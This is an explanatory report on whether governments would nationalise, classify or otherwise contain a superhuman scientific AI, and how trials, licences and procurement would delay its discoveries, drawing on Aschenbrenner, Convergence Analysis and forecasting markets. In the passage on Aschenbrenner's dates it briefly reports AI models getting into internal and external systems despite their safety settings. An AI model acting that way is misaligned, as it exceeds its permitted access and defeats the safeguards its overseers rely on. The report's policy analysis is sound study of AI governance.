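# Would governments contain a superhuman scientific AI, and how much would bureaucracy slow its discoveries?

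## What is being asked, and the terms needed

A superhuman scientific AI is one that outperforms the best human researchers across much of science, including at choosing problems and designing experiments. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, reported how much research work their systems had taken over, and neither claimed to have built a superhuman scientific AI. This report asks whether governments would contain such a system by seizing it, classifying it or restricting who may use it, and how long approvals, government purchasing and institutional habit would delay its discoveries.

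Governments could contain the system without delaying all its discoveries, or delay its discoveries without containing it. A government might let any company subscribe to the system and still require years of trials before a pharmacy could sell a drug it proposed, because drug regulators examine the drug and care little about who or what thought of it. A government might also lock the system in a military facility when most of its output was mathematical proofs and faster algorithms. People ordinarily publish and use these without asking an official, so not every benefit would have to come late.

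### What would count as superhuman

A program that beats every mathematician on one family of problems but cannot plan a chemistry experiment does not meet the definition, and neither does a very good research assistant. *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) presents such an assistant, an open-source system called OpenScientist. A scientist defines the question, and the system searches the literature, generates hypotheses, runs analyses and reports the results. It does this in minutes, and its developers say the same work takes people months. In one of five biomedical case studies, it built a model from blood proteins that predicted survival in a group of patients whose data had been held back for the test.

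Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described a "powerful AI" that overlaps with this definition and adds scale. In Longport's paraphrase, such a system would carry out tasks lasting hours or weeks without supervision, and its developer could run millions of copies, working separately or in teams. Scale is probably much of the reason a government would take an interest in a superhuman scientific AI.

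People also disagree about whether an AI system can be a discoverer at all. On 23 September Anthropic announced that a system of 950 agents (AI programs that act over many steps without a prompt for each) had made a first discovery in molecular biology. According to MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), some observers objected that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing stock of tools, so calling the AI the discoverer misdescribes how science works. For a forecast of state behaviour, who gets the credit matters less than whether the findings would keep coming if the human researchers left, or if officials took the system away.

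### How near the systems of 2026 are

Current AI systems do a good deal of research but make few of the decisions about it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every human working day. People still set the priorities, and over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic grades its own research on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26%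 of the work was at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, Anthropic's model Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. None of the work was at AL5. Both companies are assessing themselves, and their figures cover only AI research, not other sciences.

AI agents did less well in an independent test. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits, further credits for computing hardware and open access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6. One paper received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear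 rejections.

The agents could do the engineering. They debugged their own hardware environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and humans stepped in only for logistics and to ask for clearer prose. But the agents lacked judgment. They dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small, underpowered tests, and left more than half of their model credits unspent. When automated reviewers criticised a draft, they added caveats and continued in the same direction. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results. Two papers are a very small sample, the reviewers knew they were grading an AI's work, and developers have since released stronger models. Still, the test is directly relevant to the part of the definition that separates a superhuman scientist from an assistant.

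A chemistry project from the autumn suggests that this part is beginning to change. On 2 October Google and the company Molecule.one gave a loose brief to a system combining Google's Gemini 4 Argon model with Molecule.one's laboratory platform, and asked it to propose its own research direction. *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, an article by IT之家, reports that within three days the system had proposed a reaction that removes a single nitrogen atom from a molecule and joins two common building blocks in one vessel. The first 384 robotic experiments largely failed. Human chemists traced the failures to two starting materials, present in nearly all of the runs, that reacted badly with each other, which neither they nor the system had foreseen. After a change of ingredients, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded, and by 1 November the team had a reaction that worked on a wide range of starting compounds. The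 system had also hallucinated when interpreting the papers it cited.

Progress is likely to stay uneven between fields because some results are much easier to check than others, as Zitnik (2026) explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. In mathematics, a computer can check a candidate solution at negligible cost, often instantly, so a system can generate many candidates and keep the good ones. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question. *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (IO+, 2026) reports that AI systems at Google DeepMind solved nine of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems with proofs that software could formally verify. It also describes a preprint on quantum gravity that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran produced with extensive help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. No such check exists for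 the preprint, and other physicists disagree about its worth.

How long the gap will last is hard to say. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this: METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Five days later, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, based on the models it expects rather than those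 it has observed, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold, and adds that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The extrapolation seems fragile, because METR's index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and the agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues failed at work that is hard to verify. But a forecast that assumed decades of warning would be hard to defend on this evidence.

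### The system, the finding and the product

Suppose that in one month a company's AI system finds a molecule that halts a fatal heart disease in laboratory tissue, a method for breaking a common form of encryption, and a design for a cheaper nuclear reactor. A government can restrict the system, its findings or the products based on them, and it will need different tools for each.

The system consists of its weights, the trained parameters that determine its behaviour, and access to them. State containment means any government action that limits who may run an AI system, use it or learn what it found. The strongest form is nationalisation, where the state takes ownership or direct command of the developer or its project. Soft nationalisation leaves ownership private while state control grows through contracts, vetoes, security rules or minority stakes. An export-control directive is narrower,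 requiring a government licence before named goods, software or access may go to foreign countries or foreign nationals. All of these measures assume that someone still restricts access to the weights. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so governments cannot contain it by commanding a single holder.

Governments have so far focused mostly on frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the United States restricted some of them in 2026. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses the term "covered frontier models" for those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold set by the National Security Agency. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the order disclaims any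 mandatory licensing. Because the threshold concerns hacking, a system could in principle be brilliant at chemistry and still fall below it, although general models that are strong in one field tend to be strong in others.

In the invented case, containing the system would keep its next discoveries from outsiders, but it would not take back the three that exist if the company has already published them. It would also affect work on some of those three more than others. Chemists can work on the molecule without the system, whereas engineers might want to keep questioning it for years while they turn the reactor design into something a contractor can build.

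A finding is information, such as a proof, an algorithm or the structure of a molecule. States have two main ways to restrict findings. Classification is a legal status that makes it a crime for authorised holders of information to disclose it to people without clearance. In the United States, a secrecy order forbids an inventor, on security grounds, to publish or patent an invention. Controlling the codebreaking method depends almost entirely on controlling the finding, and officials would have to act before publication, because a competent programmer could turn a few pages of description into a working attack. Publishing the molecule has much milder consequences, since any chemist may learn how to make it but publication alone doesn't let patients lawfully buy it. The reactor design falls between the two, because officials might let most of it circulate and withhold whatever bears on weapons.

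The product is what somebody sells, builds or uses. For products, the order of difficulty is reversed. The drug needs trials in people and a regulator's consent. The reactor needs a licence, a site, a builder and a customer, which may well be a public body with its own purchasing rules. The codebreaking method works without anyone's permission, but the remedy is new encryption, which banks and ministries would have to buy and install at whatever speed their procurement departments allow.

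The boundary between system and product is debatable. Amodei holds that the best analogy for regulating AI is with cars, airplanes or drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill large numbers of people if designed or operated badly. If legislators adopted this view, the AI model would need something like an approval, and the heart drug would reach patients only after both the model and the drug had been cleared.

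### Counting the delay

Release delay is how long government action postpones access to a finished AI model. Approval delay is how long a product based on a discovery spends in the tests and reviews needed for permission to sell, build or use it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first use to ordinary use, for example from when the first hospital prescribes the heart drug until most cardiologists prescribe it.

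Release delay occurs once per model, while each product has its own approval delay. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials hold the system back for one month, and that the drug, found only after release, then spends eight years in trials and review. Without the release delay, the drug would reach patients in 96 months instead of 97, about 1% sooner. For the codebreaking method, that month is the entire delay. If the system finds a hundred drugs, the release delay is still one month, but each drug needs its own trials, and the hundred may compete for the same patients and reviewers.

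A fixed release delay does not accumulate from one model to the next. If officials hold every new model for a month, the public stays one month behind the developer, however many models follow. But if progress is twice as fast, users go without twice as much improvement during that month. Under nationalisation, or a ban with no end date, nobody can say how long the release delay will be. The release delay can also overlap with the time needed for trials, since a developer may use its own unreleased model to find a drug and begin trials before any outsider has access.

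Some approval delay comes from necessary testing rather than bureaucracy. If every drug regulator closed tomorrow, a careful company would still have to find out whether a molecule works in people and what side effects it has, and Zitnik's point that tests are slow and only partly informative would still apply. Forecasters disagree about how much of the delay is irreducible testing and how much is queues, paperwork and caution.

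Some people expect governments to take control of a superhuman scientific AI, because no major state would leave a technology of such military importance in private hands. Others expect governments to hold back, or to try and fail, because they depend on the AI companies, fear falling behind rivals and cannot recall what has already spread. People also disagree about how quickly the benefits would arrive. Some think trials, licences and institutional habits will set the pace, however quickly the AI produces ideas. Others expect institutions to speed up under pressure from patients, investors and foreign competitors, or expect people to bypass them.

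## The case that governments will take control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the argument for a government takeover in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. He wrote that intelligence agencies would probably start monitoring the people building such AI once prestigious scientists believed it might be close. A government could then "promptly" nationalise any project that made enough progress. Politicians might also regulate or outlaw civilian work in the field if they took the danger seriously.

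Bostrom wrote that governments *could* take control of AI projects, but he thought the projects would be hard to monitor because the research required only a personal computer. He expected projects that needed a lot of physical capital to be easier to monitor, and companies now train frontier models in data centres too large to hide, so that obstacle has mostly gone. Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, calls the passage politically naive, in part because Bostrom assumed that technology firms were not already tied to national security. But if Carrigan is right about the firms, a government that wanted control would find it easier to take.

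### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Bostrom described a possibility, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a forecast with dates. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts that the US government will have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by 2027 or 2028. He calls this a prediction rather than a recommendation, although much of the chapter explains why he thinks the government needs to step in.

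He starts with military power, arguing that superintelligence would probably make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s and that a lead of a few months could decide a war. Much of the threat he describes is scientific: new kinds of weapons, advances in synthetic biology that an enemy could weaponize, and swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy a nuclear deterrent in a first strike. Officials who believed this would regard the system as a weapon and want to know who commands it.

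Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that the same beliefs make a race for superintelligence self-defeating. If a US project promised a decisive advantage, rivals would have a reason to attack it before it succeeded, and rushing would make the developers more likely to lose control of what they built. They recommend international cooperation to control development instead. Their argument gives governments a good reason to avoid a national crash programme, but it gives them little reason to leave the technology alone, since states that agreed to limit superintelligence would have to restrict the companies able to build it.

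Aschenbrenner thinks the risk of theft alone might bring the government in. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and he doubts that any private company could protect them from an intelligence service that made stealing them its top priority. Adequate security would mean vetting and constantly monitoring researchers, limiting their freedom to leave, having them work in rooms built for handling secrets, and physically guarding the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab in the United States. But such strict security doesn't require government ownership. Defence contractors owned by shareholders already employ cleared staff and handle classified material.

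Aschenbrenner also thinks a chief executive in sole command of superintelligence could overthrow the government, and he notes that AI companies' special governance structures collapsed the first time they were tested. Democracies put elected governments in charge of their armed forces, and he expects officials to apply the same rule to superintelligence. The research group Forethought considered a similar proposal in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* and leaned against it, because merging the developers would remove rivals that can check one another and concentrate power in whoever ran the merged project, for an uncertain gain in security. The worry about a single unaccountable commander therefore applies to a government project too.

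Aschenbrenner thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow. He imagines officials having to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety measurements look ambiguous, just as they receive intelligence that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He is confident that start-ups would handle this worse than a government, but not that a government would handle it well.

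He says his "Project" might involve literal nationalisation, but he thinks it more likely that AI companies would work with the Department of Defense as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, or that cloud companies, AI labs and the government would form a joint venture. The labs would merge more or less "voluntarily", Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location.

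For scientific discoveries, the most important part of Aschenbrenner's forecast is that companies will pursue civilian uses privately, but only once "the initial peril has passed". He points to civilian nuclear power, which followed the bomb, and the Boeing 707, which used technology from military bombers, as precedents. He doesn't say how long the wait would be. If he is right, a superhuman scientific AI could exist for years while its work on weapons and defences took priority over its work on heart disease.

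The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a government will take control of AGI because it needs to. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, accepts that AGI is coming and will be essential to military competition, but denies that a state takeover follows. Aschenbrenner supports this step with an analogy to early 2020, when US officials dismissed Covid for weeks and then, almost at once, shut down the country and appropriated more than 10% of GDP. His forecast therefore depends on a shock large enough to change officials' minds.

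### What has happened to his dates

Some of the deadlines had passed by early December 2026. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reports that Aschenbrenner expected key AGI breakthroughs to leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, or by about June 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether this prediction came true, because a successful theft may leave no public trace and Gladstone AI's claim of penetration is only an assertion.

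He also expected "genuinely terrifying demonstrations" of AI, perhaps a system that hacked critical infrastructure by itself, and this has partly happened. Inc. Russia, citing The Information, reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into internal and external systems despite their safety settings. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public and gave it only to selected companies and organisations responsible for critical software. It argues that the company thereby conceded the central premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch.

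In Aschenbrenner's scenario, officials start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already recommended one in 2024. So far the answer has been no. TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reports that President Trump, in an interview with TIME, flatly rejected nationalising the leading AI labs. Apart from temporary export restrictions on Anthropic in June, Washington was still relying on voluntary checks of new models in October, although the administration was preparing its first framework for overseeing developers of superintelligence, according to Inc. Russia.

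Aschenbrenner predicted that the Project would start between late 2026 and 2028, so it is too early to call his forecast wrong. But the alarming events he expected have come roughly on schedule without triggering the political response he predicted. Either the shocks of 2026 were too small or Washington reacts to such shocks differently than he supposed. He also predicted that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) would be under way by 2028 or 2029 and that superintelligence would arrive by 2030.

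### The Manhattan Project as a measure of speed

The wartime atomic bomb programme is the usual precedent for a fast government takeover, but it began slowly. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning that a bomb might be possible. The government formed an Advisory Committee on Uranium but did little else. Enrico Fermi, who was trying to produce a chain reaction, waited months for $6,000 (about $135,000 today). Szilard believed that the authorities delayed the project by at least a year. In 1941 the British government concluded that someone would build a bomb, but according to Aschenbrenner the American committee ignored the British report for months. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941, the month the United States entered the war. The Army set up the Manhattan District, which gave the project its name,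 in August 1942.

The decision came 28 months after the letter, and the organisation 36 months after it. The government then moved quickly. It tested a bomb less than three years later, and at its peak the project cost 0.4% of US GDP, equivalent to about $100 billion a year today, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

The date this timetable gives for AI depends on which event is treated as the equivalent of Einstein's letter. If it was the commission's recommendation in 2024, the equivalent of the Manhattan District would arrive 36 months later, in late 2027, close to the middle of Aschenbrenner's range. If it was the alarm over Mythos in the spring of 2026, the date would be 2029. Neither date is very reliable, but both show that a state could eventually mobilise and still be late. If the acceleration that Cotra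 describes compounds, and superintelligence is a year away, a government that took 28 months to decide would be trying to contain a system that already existed. Aschenbrenner also argues that if the government steps in only at the end, other states will already have stolen the secrets and the weights.

The United States was also entering a war when it committed to building the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner thinks a rival's AI programme could create the same urgency in peacetime. He may be right, but the Manhattan Project isn't evidence for this because it was a wartime project.

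The comparison is weaker still on money and ownership. In 1942 only a government could pay for a bomb. *Soft Nationalization* (2024), by the research group Convergence Analysis, estimates that private investors have already put more than $1 trillion into frontier AI. Yearly commitments to Stargate, a data-centre project, are roughly equal to the Manhattan Project's peak budget relative to the size of the economy. Governments therefore have less to offer developers than they had to offer physicists. The bomb also had no customers, whereas a government that took over frontier models would have to decide what to tell the companies and people who use them every day. The Army built most of what it needed from scratch, but today's labs are spread over several competing firms, some of them integrated into corporations worth over $1 trillion each. Convergence Analysis doubts that the United States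 could find a legal and affordable way to acquire a company the size of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI.

These differences make the companies harder to seize, but governments still have motives to control them. That is why many people who reject the comparison to the Manhattan Project still predict a growing role for the state.

### Control without ownership

Convergence Analysis expects soft nationalisation instead. It starts from premises that Aschenbrenner would accept: private American labs lead the field, advanced AI will affect the balance of power, and the US government puts military and technological superiority above almost everything else. The group expects the government to tighten its control step by step as its worries grow, and to take full ownership only as a last resort, because doing so could damage the competition that put American labs ahead. It lists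 thirteen sets of policy levers, most of which range from mild to severe.

| Area | Mild levers | Severe levers |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Live monitoring, inspections, permanent government liaisons in the company | State-appointed executives, merging AI teams into a federal agency |
| Operations | Reports on large training runs, major customers and computing power | Bans on research, a government agency as sole distributor, public ownership of computing clusters |
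| Security | Incident reports, security clearances for key staff | Classified research, state ownership of inventions, conscription of researchers |
| Finance | Special taxes, minority stakes of 10–25% | Majority ownership, a full buyout |

Many of these measures have precedents in other industries. The US government permanently stations inspectors at nuclear plants. It changed the management of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 and became the majority owner of General Motors in 2009.

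Only one of the three illustrative scenarios in *Soft Nationalization* ends in full nationalisation, and it concerns a scientific AI. In the scenario, set in 2035, a biotech start-up develops an AI technique for modelling viruses to design vaccines, and finds that it also makes extremely lethal bioweapons easy to design. The government buys out the shareholders, moves the staff into a federal agency, claims the intellectual property and keeps the key technologies for itself. It also bans others from working on the technique and requires licences for related research. Vaccine researchers would lose the tool too. Convergence Analysis doesn't claim that any such event is likely, but the scenario shows how a small company with one dangerous capability could be much easier to nationalise than Google. A superhuman scientific AI would have the same kind of capability, but it would probably belong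 to a much larger company.

A reader named Akash objected that a government frightened enough of superintelligence would find a way around the legal and economic obstacles to full nationalisation. Convergence Analysis answered that the government mainly wants control over cyber operations, weapons and what rivals can obtain, and may see little extra value in owning AI. The group also expected officials to take several years to become as worried as AI researchers are, and to try milder measures in the meantime. Another reader wondered whether Washington could gain as much control through informal, unannounced pressure.

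The events of 2026 fit this version better than Aschenbrenner's. Early in the year Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon because it would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review treats this dispute as the sort that makes nationalisation plausible, since a military that depends on a model will not accept a supplier's veto for long. It predicts escalation in stages. The government first demands information about models, then makes some training and releases conditional on its permission, then draws the labs into classified work and directs some of their capacity. Outright nationalisation becomes a serious option only if those measures fail or a crisis occurs. Four things could speed this up:

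- a model that crosses a widely recognised threshold of danger, such as autonomous research or help with biological engineering;
- a major advance that officials learn about too late or can't evaluate;
- military dependence on frontier models;
- a Chinese breakthrough or a similar geopolitical shock.

A superhuman scientific AI would certainly count as the first and could easily bring about the others. According to the article, the United States is not close to formal nationalisation, and the labs will probably remain private while coming to resemble defence contractors. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, but the article treats this as contingency planning rather than an immediate plan.

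Around the time of the Pentagon dispute, two chief executives spoke about nationalisation, according to Futurism. Alex Karp of Palantir, a software company with large military contracts, warned that Silicon Valley would bring it on itself if it took everyone's white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military. Unlike Aschenbrenner's argument, his doesn't require superintelligence, only anger among voters and at the Pentagon. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project" but that this didn't seem very likely "on the current trajectory". In the autumn, according to Inc. Russia, he told OpenAI's staff about three ways that control over advanced AI might develop, none of which was a takeover by one government. One was an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Another was a merger of the large labs, or a common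 organisation above them, that would supply models to its member countries. In the third, a single developer becomes so rich from self-improving AI that it can deprive the others of computing power.

### Public stakes in AI companies

Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that the nationalisation of AI has already begun. He thinks most democracies are unlikely to seize a company like OpenAI, but that nationalisation usually starts with equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government purchasing, export controls, the allocation of computing power, and national-security vetoes rather than seizure. He sees the same pattern outside the United States, citing reports that India may take a small stake in Sarvam AI in return for public support.

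Serious talk of the US government taking stakes in AI companies began in June 2026, when Trump said that he wanted to meet "12 or 15 executives" from the companies to discuss giving something back to the public. In July the Financial Times reported that Altman was floating a plan for each leading AI company to give the government 5% of its equity (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). OpenAI's 5% would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation, according to a CNBC report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (Masnick, 2026). Masnick considers the plan a payment to keep Trump from attacking the companies. On 1 October, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported that when TIME asked Trump about stakes in the two companies,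 he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He ruled out nationalisation in the same interview.

Trump has made similar deals elsewhere. Sen's *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?* lists the government's 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, taken in August 2025, its stakes in several mining companies, and its "golden share" in US Steel. A golden share usually carries a veto over major decisions, so it can give a government real power without a large holding.

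But the proposed government stakes in AI companies are a weak form of control. A passive 5% holding gives the Treasury money but doesn't restrict anyone's use of a model, so it isn't containment. Kalash wants the holding to stay passive, with the shares in an independent fund whose voting rights are capped or suspended. He recognizes that AI companies might welcome this as political insurance, since a government that profits from a company may be slower to investigate it or break it up. A public stake could therefore make strict containment less likely, because any order that cut the company's sales would also cost the government money.

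Nvidia's experience in 2026 is better evidence of government control than the proposed stakes are. Trump told its chief executive, Jensen Huang, that he would not let the company sell certain chips "unless he gave the United States of America a ...". In January the government published a rule that made some sales to China conditional on giving it a share of the proceeds, estimated at 15–20% in Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'*. In late November Nvidia's board reinstated Huang less than two weeks after dismissing him, allegedly under intense lobbying from the White House. The White House said Trump had been "totally involved", while Huang denied that the president had pressured the board, Sen reports. If the allegation is true, Washington influenced who runs the most important supplier in AI without owning a share of it. Trump said the next day that it was "probably not too late" for the government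 to take a share.

Other people want nationalisation for reasons unrelated to security. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that public ownership could align the companies' models with democratic values rather than profit. They propose nationalising the companies if investors reject them. This is advocacy, and it gives a forecaster little evidence of what the administration intends.

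Bostrom raised the prospect of nationalisation in 2014 but argued against it in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He points out that a project owned by the United States would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership and influence. He prefers private companies with shareholders all over the world, legal devices to deter expropriation, and government rules on what the companies may build and sell. Investors and foreign governments with large stakes would have a reason to resist a seizure, so his proposal could make nationalisation less likely. Under his proposal, the government could still vet staff, block products and halt the development of more advanced models until developers met its safety standards.

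### What forecasters expect

IAPS's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* describes the workshop that produced the most detailed estimate. Forecasters and subject-matter experts studied how governments and companies had developed earlier innovations, such as the computer and the atomic bomb, then estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first "AIR-10", the workshop's label for a very advanced AI system. They assumed that someone in the United States would build one by 2035. The average estimate was 34% (28% among forecasters and 40% among subject-matter experts), with an average 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%.

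The full report divides the 34% by route: 14 points for a government-led consortium, 9 for a single private contractor, 4 for a government laboratory, 4 for a nationalised company and 3 for legal compulsion of a private company. So the participants put the chance that the government would lead by nationalising or compelling an existing company at about 7%, and thought it much more likely to lead through partnerships and contracts.

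Forecasting platforms have asked about nationalisation more directly. Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* collects volunteers' predictions. People bet play money on Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized in the US?* and related questions. Octagon AI, a website that analyses prediction markets, gives the price of a contract on whether the United States will take control of an AI company or project.

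| Source | Event | Probability | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | The group that develops the first AGI belongs to a nationalised organisation | 12% (69 forecasters) | December 2024 |
| Manifold | A top US lab is nationalised by 2030 | 42% | January 2025 |
| Manifold | OpenAI is nationalised, or the government applies the Defense Production Act to it, by mid-2030 | 32% | January 2025 |
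| Manifold | The US or UK nationalises a frontier lab by 2035 | 44% | January 2025 |
| Octagon AI | The US takes control of an AI company or project before 2030 | 40% | June 2026 |

The Manifold figures are hard to reconcile. They give a 42% chance for a top American lab by 2030 and 44% for either country by 2035, so adding the United Kingdom and five more years raises the chance by only two points. This suggests that few people were trading carefully. Metaculus's question is about whoever develops AGI first, so it would count a Chinese state project but not the nationalisation of an American company that came second. Every figure in the table predates Trump's refusal in October.

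The definition of nationalisation also matters a great deal. Manifold's question about the first nationalised US lab excludes a relationship like the one between the government and its military contractors, which is the arrangement Aschenbrenner considers most likely. His Project could begin on schedule, with the labs working on classified contracts and their best models reserved for the state, and people who had bet on nationalisation would still lose.

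## The case that governments will hold back or fail

Aschenbrenner and Convergence Analysis both assume that officials who come to fear an AI system will want to control it and will succeed. Some sceptics expect governments to leave a superhuman scientific AI alone because containing it would cost too much. Others expect governments to try but fail, because they noticed too late or the capability had already spread. A bad enough accident could change a reluctant government's mind in a week, but it would do little to help a government that lacked the means to contain the AI.

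### Reasons to leave the companies alone

On 29 September 2026 President Trump promised to "never stifle the growth of a technology" that he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot," he added (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). That day he and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord, but he would not support government-imposed "guardrails" (The Journal, *After a packed-out White House lunch, Trump and tech bosses agree*).

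His main reason is China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said earlier that month, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. If two states are racing, the one that pauses loses ground and gains little safety, because the other carries on. Pausing looks even worse when the lead is small. Adam Thierer (2025), a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee that he was stunned by how fast China had caught up.

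But Aschenbrenner expects the same rivalry to lead to a government takeover. An official worried about China might let a company keep training its models but forbid it to sell access abroad, so that Chinese laboratories could not use them. Rivalry therefore makes pauses and bans less likely, but probably makes export controls and secrecy more likely.

Governments also have a financial reason to avoid slowing AI development. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, share prices fell on the prospect of one, and Trump wrote, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!", according to Hindustan Times' *'Only control AI needs is high IQ President'*. The companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure, and a government that taxes their profits and their builders' wages would lose revenue if the spending stopped. Vice President JD Vance had earlier warned in Paris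 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", a remark that the R Street Institute quoted with approval. Money is a strong reason to avoid a general slowdown but a much weaker reason to avoid an order aimed at one model, which would hurt one company and might please its competitors. Supporting the spending also carries political risks, since voters in both parties have opposed new data centres.

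Industry's influence on government is harder to forecast, because business leaders disagree about how much control there should be and the outcome depends on who is in favour at the time. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026 as the result of a struggle among people with access to the president, including the investor David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. In September, Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported a slowdown, while Huang of Nvidia called the risks overblown. Trump sided with Huang and called the worries "a hoax". Sacks said that Amodei's proposal looked like regulatory capture, in which established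 companies obtain rules that hold back newer ones.

Thierer objects to state control on principle. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he distinguishes "hard" nationalisation (outright government ownership) from the "soft" kind (equity stakes and wealth-sharing "partnerships"). Convergence Analysis uses the term soft nationalisation more broadly. He rejects both because they share the premise that AI is "too important to be left to competitive markets and decentralized experimentation".

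Thierer argues that markets are a process of discovery. Nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, so many firms try different ones and the failures go out of business. A government that co-owned AI systems would have to decide which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop, and political judgment would replace this trial and error. He also sees dangers to free speech and national competitiveness, and thinks broad-based taxes or generally applicable regulations could address people's concerns about AI. His point about discovery has some force in science too. If a state project put its superhuman scientific AI to work on weapons first, nobody would know which medicines the same months of computing might have produced.

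However, the essay is evidence against the view that governments will hold back, because Thierer wrote it in response to growing support for state ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government own half of each large AI company, and senior Trump officials had held early talks with developers about shares or profits. Thierer's principles would also permit some containment, since a rule that restricted dangerous capabilities for every developer could count as generally applicable regulation.

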